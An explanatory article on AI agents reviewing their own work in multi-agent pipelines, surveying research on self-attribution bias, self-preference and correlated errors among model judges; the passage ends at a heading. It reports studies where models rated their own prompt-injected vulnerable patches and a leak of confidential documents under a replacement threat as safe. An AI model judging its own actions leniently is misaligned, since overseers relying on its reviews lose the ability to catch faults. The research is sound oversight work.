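# When an AI agent judges its own work: oversight failures in opaque multi-agent systems

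## How multi-agent pipelines act, judge and ask for approval

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with tools that let it act and observe the results. Some companies now split a task among several agents, so that one plans, others do the work, and another decides whether the work is correct, safe or finished. A person may still have to approve the outcome, but often sees it late and in summary. Supervision is a problem in these systems because the agent that judges the work may be the agent that did it, a copy of that agent, or a different model that makes the same mistakes.

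Kerner (2026) reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote, and only 14% said their organisations have clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and apply them consistently. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and stands to gain from concern about the subject. The 47% may also combine different arrangements, since an agent that rereads its own patch and a second copy that starts with no context both fit the description.

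### The parts of a pipeline

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the software that turns a model into an agent. A harness translates the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. A scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, memory and services. The agent then repeats a short cycle of planning, acting and observing. "Planning" here means producing output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, and doesn't imply understanding or intent.

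A model's context is all the input it has when it produces its next output: the instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results of its tool calls. A model in a fresh context has none of the earlier conversation. An agent's trace is the record of its messages, tool calls and results, and for a long task it can be far longer than any reviewer would read.

When several agents share a task, an orchestrator hands parts of it to subagents. In Anthropic's research tool, for example, a lead agent analyses the user's request, devises a strategy and launches several specialised subagents that search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that commercial coding agents use the same pattern, but that organisations elsewhere rarely connected agents deliberately.

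The executor is the agent that does the work or takes the action, and the judge is the model or agent that decides whether the result is acceptable. These are roles, so one agent can hold both within the same minute.

A gate is a point where work stops until a judge or a person lets it through. A judge's verdict does not have to control whether work passes a gate. On the code-hosting site GitHub, the AI reviewer Copilot code review ends every review with an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but that assessment alone does not count toward the requirements for merging. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option for administrators to let Copilot submit approvals that do count, and to limit those approvals to chosen file paths. The option is in public preview and off by default.

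### One change, from request to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks for a small change that locks an account after five wrong passwords. The orchestrator reads the request and the existing code and writes a plan, which nobody checks in this example.

The orchestrator then assigns one subagent the counter that records failed attempts and another the message that the customer sees. Each works from the orchestrator's description of its part and sees the developer's own words only if the orchestrator passes them on. Nobody checks the description either. Reid and colleagues illustrate the danger with a travel request. A chatbot accurately reports that an employee needs flights to Sydney, but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the employee is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

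The executor writes the code and runs the first check, which consists of the project's tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious patterns in code). In the second check, another agent reads the diff, which is the list of changed lines, and gives a verdict. The executor fixes what this judge flagged, opens a pull request (the formal proposal to merge the change into the shared code) and writes a summary for the human colleague who must approve it. The summary is also model output, and the tests don't detect omissions in it. In the third and last check, the colleague reads the summary, and perhaps the diff, and signs off.

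Real pipelines can have more layers. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the path of a change to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude itself writes about 90% of the agent's code. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, build and linter, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. Every pull request must pass a set of automated tests. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel while others vote on each finding, and a separate pass checks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier sets whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, but some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The checks run again in the merge queue. Anthropic's staff use the new version before the public does, and the team can roll it back.

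The team's stated goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. Wang reports that from June to September 2026 the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company that makes the tool, and reverts reflect only the faults that somebody noticed.

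GitHub's coding agent follows a similar order. It runs Copilot code review on its own changes, revises them, and only then requests a person's review. Scanners also check for vulnerable code, leaked credentials and unsafe dependencies. If any of these tools finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it and summarises what it did, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025). GitHub tells developers that by the time they are asked to look, "someone already went through it", but that reviewer is another part of Copilot. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests that bots open, including those from its own cloud agent.

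### Separation of duties

Accountants have a much older rule against this concentration of roles, called separation of duties. If one clerk can approve a payment, hold the money and keep the books, that clerk can steal and hide the theft, or make an honest mistake that nobody else sees. The rule gives these powers to different people. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) tells managers in federal agencies to consider separating authority, custody and accounting, and to design other controls where separation is impractical. It also acknowledges that separating duties cannot rule out collusion, in which two or more employees act together.

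Reid and colleagues list practices that organisations can extend to agents, including the rule that no single actor may both initiate and approve a consequential action. GitHub applies a version of this rule to people. A developer who asks Copilot for a pull request may approve it, but GitHub does not count that approval toward the required number, so someone else must approve the pull request before it is merged.

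The rule works less well between agents. Two clerks have separate minds and their own reasons to stay honest, and can collude only by agreeing to, whereas two instances of one model can miss the same fault without any agreement. Reid and colleagues add that a single flaw can repeat across every instance of an agent, and that the threat of dismissal deters employees but not software.

### Four degrees of independence

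Pipelines differ in how much the judge shares with the executor. At one extreme, the judgement takes place in the same conversation, where the executor finishes the work and is then asked whether it is right. The model then has every detail of what happened, which is useful, but it also has the executor's assumptions and statement that the job is done. Models tend to rate an action more favourably when the conversation makes it look like their own, which researchers call self-attribution bias.

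A judge with a fresh context does not see the executor's conversation, so in the online shop it would read the diff without the executor's case for it. But it is still the same model. Suppose the executor stored the count of wrong passwords in the visitor's browser, where an attacker can erase it. If the model tends to overlook that kind of fault, a fresh copy will tend to overlook it too. The copy also cannot detect that the executor skipped a test unless it receives the trace or can run the test itself.

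A different model has different training and therefore some different blind spots. How much they differ has to be measured, because two models can still make mistakes on the same items more often than chance would predict, a pattern known as correlated errors. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to audit which of their agents share a base model, fine-tuning data or prompting strategy, especially where one model evaluates another.

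The check most independent of the executor is one that is not a model, such as a test suite, a compiler or a scanner for leaked passwords. A well-written summary does not affect its result. But its coverage is limited, because a test suite finds only what somebody thought to test for. Tests written by the executor can also repeat its mistakes. If the executor misreads "five wrong passwords" as five per hour and then writes both the code and the tests, the tests contain the same misreading and the code passes them.

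Knowing which product a company uses is not enough to tell which of these arrangements it has. For example, GitHub lets users choose the model behind its coding agent, and changing that one setting can change whether the executor and its reviewer share a model.

### What "agent-as-a-judge" means

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced this term for one agentic system evaluating another, though the phrase can sound like self-judgement. The paper's judge examined the work of three separate coding systems and agreed with a panel of human experts more closely than an ordinary model judge did. The term does not specify whether the judge shares a model or a context with the executor.

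You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define the difference formally. An ordinary model judge *J* takes the item under evaluation, *x*, and the context that somebody supplies, *C*, and returns a verdict:

*ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*)

Evidence that is missing from both *x* and *C* stays missing. An agentic judge starts from a state *s*₀ that holds the item and any initial context. At each step *t* it takes an action *a*ₜ, such as opening a file or rerunning a test, and gets back an observation *o*ₜ. It adds the observation to its state, and when the evaluation ends at step *T* it derives the verdict from everything it has gathered:

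*s*ₜ₊₁ = *u*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), and finally *ŷ* = *g*(*s*_T)

For the password change, an ordinary judge reads the diff and the executor's statement that the tests pass, while an agentic judge can run the tests itself.

The definition from You and colleagues requires at least one step that obtains evidence, verifies a specific point, or reassesses a judgement using another check's findings, and the result must inform what follows. Role names, additional calls and voting are not enough on their own. If a company labels three copies of a model "security expert", "senior engineer" and "sceptic", and each copy returns an overall score, the system is still an ordinary judge run three times.

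### Three kinds of opacity

Even a judge with tools can inspect only what the system exposes. Engineers call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot see its intermediate steps, or cannot in practice follow them. In multi-agent systems, the term covers three conditions that need different remedies.

The model itself is opaque because of how a neural network computes. Its developers can print out every number in it and still not know why it produced a particular line of code. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reid and colleagues warn that this text can differ from the strategy the model acts on, but they still consider it one of the best available ways to understand an agent's decision.

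A pipeline can be opaque even when each agent's log is complete and readable. The plan is in the orchestrator's context, the reason for a piece of code is in a subagent's, and the objections are in the judge's. A reviewer who wants to know why the shop's counter resets at midnight has to piece the answer together from all of them. Better records help, and Reid and colleagues recommend handoffs in a fixed, human-readable format that states the objective, sender, receiver and delegated task.

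A system behind a supplier's interface is opaque because outsiders lack access to it. When one company's agent deals with another company's, neither side can inspect the other's design, configuration or running state, and each keeps its own logs, though the other company may know exactly what happened. Reid and colleagues propose shared agreements and shared infrastructure, since neither company can impose a remedy alone.

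### What reaches the human approver

The quality of the judge affects the person at the end of the pipeline, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. One judge catches 80% of the faulty changes, a miss rate of 20%, while another catches only 40%. Both block 5% of good changes, which is their false alarm rate.

| | No judge | Judge catches 80% | Judge catches 40% |
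|---|---|---|---|
| Good changes passed | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Faulty changes passed | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| All changes passed | 1,000 | 875 | 915 |
| Faulty share of what passed | 10% | 2.3% | 6.6% |

The human approver sees only the changes that passed, each with a favourable verdict. The weaker judge lets through three times as many faults, yet its pipeline looks better on the usual counts because 40 more changes pass and the number blocked falls from 125 to 85. To notice the difference, the approver would have to read the changes and find the faults, which occur in about one in 44 changes with the stronger judge and one in 15 with the weaker.

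Adding a second judge helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. If a second judge with the same error rates checks the changes that the stronger judge passed, and the two err independently, it stops 16 of the 20 remaining faulty changes. The approver then receives about 816 changes, of which 4 (0.5%) are faulty. If the second judge is a copy that always reaches the same verdict as the first, all 20 faulty changes still reach the approver, each passed by both judges.

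## Judging an action in the conversation that produced it

Asking the executor to judge its own work in the same conversation takes less computation than asking a new judge, because the software can reuse the computation the model has already done on that conversation, while a new judge has to read the material from the start. But the executor's verdict tends to be worse. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rated an action as more correct or less risky when they saw it inside the conversation that produced it than when they saw the same action outside that conversation.

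### The same action in three formats

A chat model receives a conversation as a sequence of turns, each marked as the user's or as the assistant's, meaning the model's own. Khullar and colleagues used these turns to build three formats. In the same-turn format, the model writes a patch and then rates it in a single response to one request. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. The baseline is a fresh context, in which the first user message contains the patch and asks the model to rate it. Nothing in that message implies that the model wrote the patch.

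The researchers also varied who had really produced the action. Judging is on-policy when the model rates what it has just produced, and off-policy when it rates fixed material from another model or a person. Off-policy material can go into an assistant turn so it looks like the model's own work. This let the researchers separate the effect of the format from the effect of true authorship.

The experiments covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (the paper's list has eleven names), the newest from August 2025. The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, with tests that check whether a patch works. To get enough faulty patches, the researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. Each model wrote patches and rated their correctness on a ten-point scale.

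In a second coding task, on security, the researchers added code comments disguised as notes from the project's maintainers, with instructions to use unsafe practices such as insecure shell commands. These comments were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model followed the comment and wrote vulnerable code, then asked it how risky the patch was and whether to approve it.

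In the computer-use tasks, models rated the risk of actions such as clicking a link in an email. One set had 200 prepared scenarios, half of them with phishing or scam emails. None of the actions in that set came from the model under test. In another set, the model handled a company's email while threatened with being replaced, and it could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

For each item *i*, the researchers subtracted the baseline rating from the rating under self-attribution:

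Δ(*i*) = *r*_self(*i*) − *r*_base(*i*)

A patch that scores 4 for correctness in a fresh context and 7 in the conversation has a difference of +3. On the risk scale, leniency produces a negative difference, such as a drop from 9 to 6.

### Incorrect work gains the most

Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution raised the ratings of incorrect patches more than those of correct ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. A developer therefore can't undo the effect just by raising the pass mark, as they could if every rating rose by the same amount.

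They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the judge rates a random patch that passes its tests above a random patch that fails, with ties counted as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In a fresh context, the judge scored 0.99 on its own patches, so it misordered about one pair in 100. It scored 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, misordering about eight and eleven pairs in 100.

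The effect on approvals was larger. In one setting, self-attribution made a judge five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a prompt injection. All the patches in that task were vulnerable by design, so each additional approval was a mistake.

Some ratings reversed completely. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals towards greater strictness were five to ten times rarer. An earlier paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports a milder version of the same pattern. Models that the experimenters had forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

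Khullar and colleagues found the bias in every model they tested, but not in every combination of model and task. It was weaker and less consistent on essays and multiple-choice questions. In the computer-use tasks, they excluded cases where a model either refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action or substituted a safer one.

### Why the usual test misses the problem

To test a judge, developers normally collect examples with known answers and see how the judge rates them. Because a fixed collection is easy to reuse, the examples usually come from other models or from people, which makes the test off-policy.

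In the coding task, that test would not have revealed the problem. On another model's patches, the judge scored 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, the same as in a fresh context. Its score fell only on its own patches, to 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the previous-turn format. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example sets a pass mark of 7 because almost no faulty patch in its test collection scored that high. In use, the judge rates patches it has just written, and some faulty ones that deserve a 5 get a 7 and pass, despite the good test result.

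Khullar and colleagues report these figures inconsistently. They name Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge in the text, but in the caption to the matching plot, GPT-5 rates its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the judge differs between the ratings of own and others' work, which could explain part of the gap. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 on a model's own patches doesn't have this problem. In a larger comparison, the researchers also paired each judge with patches by each of the other models. The inflation was concentrated where judge and author were the same, which supports the general pattern.

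Off-policy tests can detect the bias in some tasks. Ratings also shifted in the 200 computer-use scenarios, where the model had produced none of the actions. But a developer can't know in advance whether an off-policy test will detect the bias in their task, so it is safer to test the judge on its own recent output, in the same format the real system uses.

This matters for confessions, a technique in which a model reports on its own conduct afterwards. In the comments on the LessWrong post about *Self-Attribution Bias*, Gabriel Wu wrote that confessions use the previous-turn format and asked whether models using it judge themselves more leniently than they judge others. After seeing the ratings for each pair of models, Wu concluded that they do. In the same data, judges working in a fresh context rated their own patches about as strictly as other models' patches.

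### Why "you wrote this" has little effect

Telling a model in a fresh context that it wrote a patch seems to have little effect on how it rates the patch. Khullar and colleagues tested this with identical insecure patches, telling the judge that it had written the patch, that a different model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings under the three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale.

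This is probably because the statement changes very little about the situation. The patch is still in a user's message, submitted for review, and the sentence about its author is just more text. In the previous-turn format, the patch is in the model's own turn, and the rating continues from it. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave coherently may distort their judgement here, because a harsh rating would contradict what the model has just done. Actual authorship also matters, since the same format has less effect with another model's patch. The researchers think that models recognise their own answers, but they have not established how.

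Some newer models also react little to a stated author. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company tested whether its models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. The difference was below 0.2 points out of ten for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed measurable favouritism. These are good results for the two stronger models, but because the test changed only the stated author, they are not evidence that those models can judge their work in the conversation that produced it.

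Labels matter more in some other situations. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models faced arguments against their answers, and each abandoned its answer more often when told that the argument was its own earlier reasoning, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. The label may have more effect there because it gives the model a reason to trust an argument that it has to accept or reject, whereas the model can inspect a patch for itself.

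A model's earlier answer can influence its later one without any label. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice from a fictitious second model, and let it answer again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice, and 32.5% when the researchers replaced that choice with "xx". Some of the changes in the hidden condition came from random variation between the two attempts. But when the first choice was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer.

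Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of its code. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either. Longer reasoning still starts from the same conversation, so the model can build on the executor's assumptions as easily as question them. In some cases the bias did weaken, perhaps because a long stretch of new text makes the action look less like the model's own.

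### Errors that models fix only when they come from outside

A model that judges its own work too leniently could still be useful if it corrected its mistakes when asked to look again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023), an early test of this, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The models often replaced right answers with wrong ones. The paper attributed some of the gains reported in previous studies to a flawed method, in which the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% under that method.

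The models of 2023 might simply have been unable to recognise their errors. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated inability from failure to act by putting the same error in two places. In one condition the user's message contains the error, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the error is at the end of the model's own turn, and the model continues from there. Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as the share of a model's correcting ability that disappears when the error is its own:

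blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn) ÷ (accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is in the user's turn, but in only 28 when the error is in its own turn, its blind spot is 65%. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

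Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which shows that the models were able to correct themselves. Tsui attributes the failure to training data, which contains many polished answers and hardly any in which the writer makes a mistake and then corrects it. Reasoning models, whose training contains many such corrections, had little or no blind spot. This is consistent with the finding that reasoning failed to remove self-attribution bias, because Tsui tested whether a model repairs an error as it continues working, while Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge an action already completed.

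The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors and is a poor guide to how often models miss mistakes in normal use. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own output, then showed them to the models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. They may lack the knowledge to recognise the rest, in which case rearranging the conversation would not help.

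*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's ability to catch an error depends on the role of the message containing it. The researchers put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. They repeated the request with the same claim in a user's message, a tool's response or a block labelled as memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of these outside roles significantly increased how often the model identified the claim as wrong. With Llama-3.3-70B on mathematics, for example, the rate rose from zero to 87% when the claim appeared as memory.

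In a test with Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points. Telling the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors did not help either. It then flagged 3.3% of the wrong claims, compared with 16.7% after the ordinary request for an audit and 70% when the claim appeared as memory. Adding "be sceptical of your own work" to a prompt may therefore help very little.

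Each combination in this experiment had only 30 problems, and models that already flagged most errors generally gained less. The change of role also had little effect on final answers. The models often recalculated the correct result without mentioning the wrong step. This is still a problem for a reviewer who relies on the trace, because the trace contains a false statement that nobody has flagged.

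Newer models can correct their own work better than those of 2023, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models or model families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Self-correction worked best on satisfiability problems, where the model has to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, which is hard to do but easy to check. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on these problems from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%.

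On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, where a model can't check an answer as directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. Stav and colleagues found larger gains on tasks that other models had rated as easier to verify. The blanket conclusion of 2023 is therefore out of date, but its explanation, that a second look helps when the model can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one, still holds up fairly well. The experiments didn't include code, where some properties are easy to check and others, such as whether a patch does what the customer meant, are not.

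### What a fresh context repairs

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the transcript and the action into a new context and asking for the judgement there, which they think makes the failure relatively easy to avoid. They note that their tasks and prompts were simple. They did not test long working sessions with many turns, or the effect of software shortening a long transcript to make it fit. They had few cases in which a model took a seriously harmful action of its own accord. Some of their material was also not fully on-policy, which may have made the bias look smaller than it is in real use.

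In a direct test of this remedy, reviews in a fresh session scored little better than a single review in the original session. For *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under different conditions. The fresh-session review had an F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were justified, of 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%.

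Song initially reported a clear advantage over the single review as well, but withdrew that claim after finding that one set of records could not be verified. The small difference doesn't show that the remedy fails, because the errors were planted rather than made by the model, and Khullar and colleagues found little bias in coding tasks under that condition. The low scores are more worrying, since even in a fresh session the model found only 27% of the errors, and more than two thirds of its complaints did not match any error.

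*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested fresh reviewers on patches that the same model had actually written. A separate agent received the task and the patch, could read the whole codebase but not run it, and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in which solutions change 107 lines on average.

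| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

These reviewers saw none of the executor's conversation, yet they could barely tell good patches from bad ones. They did far worse than the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured in a fresh context, probably in part because the tasks were harder. Another reason to treat the 0.99 as specific to its setting is Wu's observation on LessWrong that almost all the judges scored GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. Wu asked whether model judges were simply a weak signal in this setup. A fresh context can remove the leniency that comes from the conversation, but the judge is still limited by the model's ability to evaluate the work.

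The new context must also exclude the executor's assurances. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from a memory block 3.3% of the time by default, but 70% of the time when they instructed it to treat the memory as true and not verify it. An orchestrator that passes on a patch with the note "already tested, just confirm" could undo much of the new context's benefit in the same way.

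Kaddour and colleagues had some success when they instead told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of success because it matched similar code nearby. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Across all three models, the instruction reduced the share of failing patches that reviewers rated as likely successes from 72% to 45%. It may also have helped Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro tell good patches from bad, though the sample was too small to be sure. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by almost the same amount for good and bad patches, so it got no better at telling them apart.

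## Using the same or a similar model as a separate judge

A judge that runs the same model as the executor in a fresh context doesn't see the executor's conversation, but it shares the executor's blind spots. It may also overrate work like its own, a bias researchers call self-preference. Using a different model as the judge reduces both problems, though by less than one might expect.

Self-preference differs from self-attribution bias, which comes from the format of the conversation. Researchers usually measure self-preference in a fresh context, without telling the judge who wrote what.

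### Recognition or familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then saw its own summary paired with one by another model or a person, and was asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. Every pair was shown in both orders, because order alone changed many answers. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of pairs when the order changed, and Llama 2 in 89%.

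GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time without special training. Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and 500 examples were enough to raise their accuracy above 90%. The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, followed the same trend. This supports the idea that recognition causes preference, but the researchers acknowledge that the correlation does not prove it.

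The study also had no human verdicts on the summaries, so a model that preferred its own summaries may sometimes have been right. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) addressed this by using 33,000 conversations in which people had compared replies from two models. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other reply, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested, three of which underrated their own replies.

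Wataoka and colleagues proposed familiarity as the cause. They measured it with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of *n* tokens (words or parts of words), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A text has low perplexity for a model when the model assigns high probabilities to its tokens, as it usually does with text it wrote itself. Most of the judges favoured low-perplexity replies more than people did, and for most it made little difference whether the judge had written the reply. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, so they could not test whether perplexity explains its bias.

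The cause of the bias matters when a company chooses a judge. If a judge favours its own output because it recognises it, a different model should be free of the bias. But if it favours any text that reads as familiar, a judge from another supplier may still favour an executor with a similar writing style.

### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from harmful self-preference by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven other models. For this analysis, the researchers kept only the pairs with exactly one correct answer.

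They calculated two percentages. The first is how often a judge was correct when it chose its own answer. The second is how often it chose its own answer when that answer was wrong. Both can be high at once. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in 880 of those and in 80 of the other 100. Then it is correct in about 92% of the pairs where it chooses its own answer, but it also chooses its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

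Qwen2.5-72B, the best-performing judge, showed this pattern. On the mathematics problems, it was justified about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the alternative was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on those problems and 73% of the time on factual questions. These error rates matter more for oversight, because a judge's purpose is to catch wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. Writing out reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency, and models trained to reason at length showed it least.

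### What remains after a fairer comparison

Even the 86% may exaggerate the bias. The questions a model gets wrong tend to be hard for it, and a judge that can't solve a problem may choose the wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer in the pair stayed the same. They defined self-preference as the difference between the two results:

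Δ = *P*(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − *P*(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

One study repeated the experiments from four earlier papers, including those of Panickssery and Chen, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

| Judge and task | Chose its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
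|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code | 25.8% | +10.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The first row is not directly comparable with Chen's 86%, because Roytburg and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the judge's votes, while Chen's team counted final verdicts. Each row is based on only 20 to 59 wrong answers, since strong models make few mistakes on these tasks.

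The last row covers one of the two sets of news articles in Panickssery's original study. On that set, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries, the opposite of self-preference. On the other set, the difference was 22.8 points in the same direction. Both results depend on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were inferior.

Some self-preference remains after the control. It is clearest in the larger Qwen and Llama models on factual questions, but also appears in translation and in following open-ended instructions. The control also changes how the models rank. On code, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest self-preference rates before the control and the highest after it.

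The two teams also disagree about reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in several Qwen models. This may be because they only asked ordinary models to reason, whereas Chen's largest reductions came from models trained for it. Or reasoning may have made Chen's judges better at the task in general, which would lower the rate without affecting any bias towards themselves.

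The control is good evidence that earlier work overstated self-preference, but it also shows that a judge can be unreliable without favouring its own answers. In the first row of the table, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred another model's wrong answer to the correct one about a third of the time. A faulty patch does the same harm whether the judge favoured it or couldn't tell it was faulty, and replacing the judge with a model of similar ability removes only the favouritism.

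### When the judge shares the mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often different models make the same mistakes. It compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the paper looks only at questions that both models got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong option.

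When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One pair of models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

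Some of the agreement has explanations other than a shared gap in knowledge. Question writers make some wrong options more tempting than others, so models will agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose at random. If an answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will also seem to err together when they are right.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect on judging by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models' answers. Such a judge passes a wrong answer whenever it gave the same wrong answer. Suppose an executor gets 100 questions wrong, and the judge gets 50 of those questions wrong too. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those 50, the judge passes 30 wrong answers. If they agreed only by chance, it would pass about 17.

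Judge models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that has the wrong answer marks the correct answer as wrong. A company that uses a small, cheap model to check a stronger executor may therefore reject good work as well as approve bad work.

### Measuring how alike two models are

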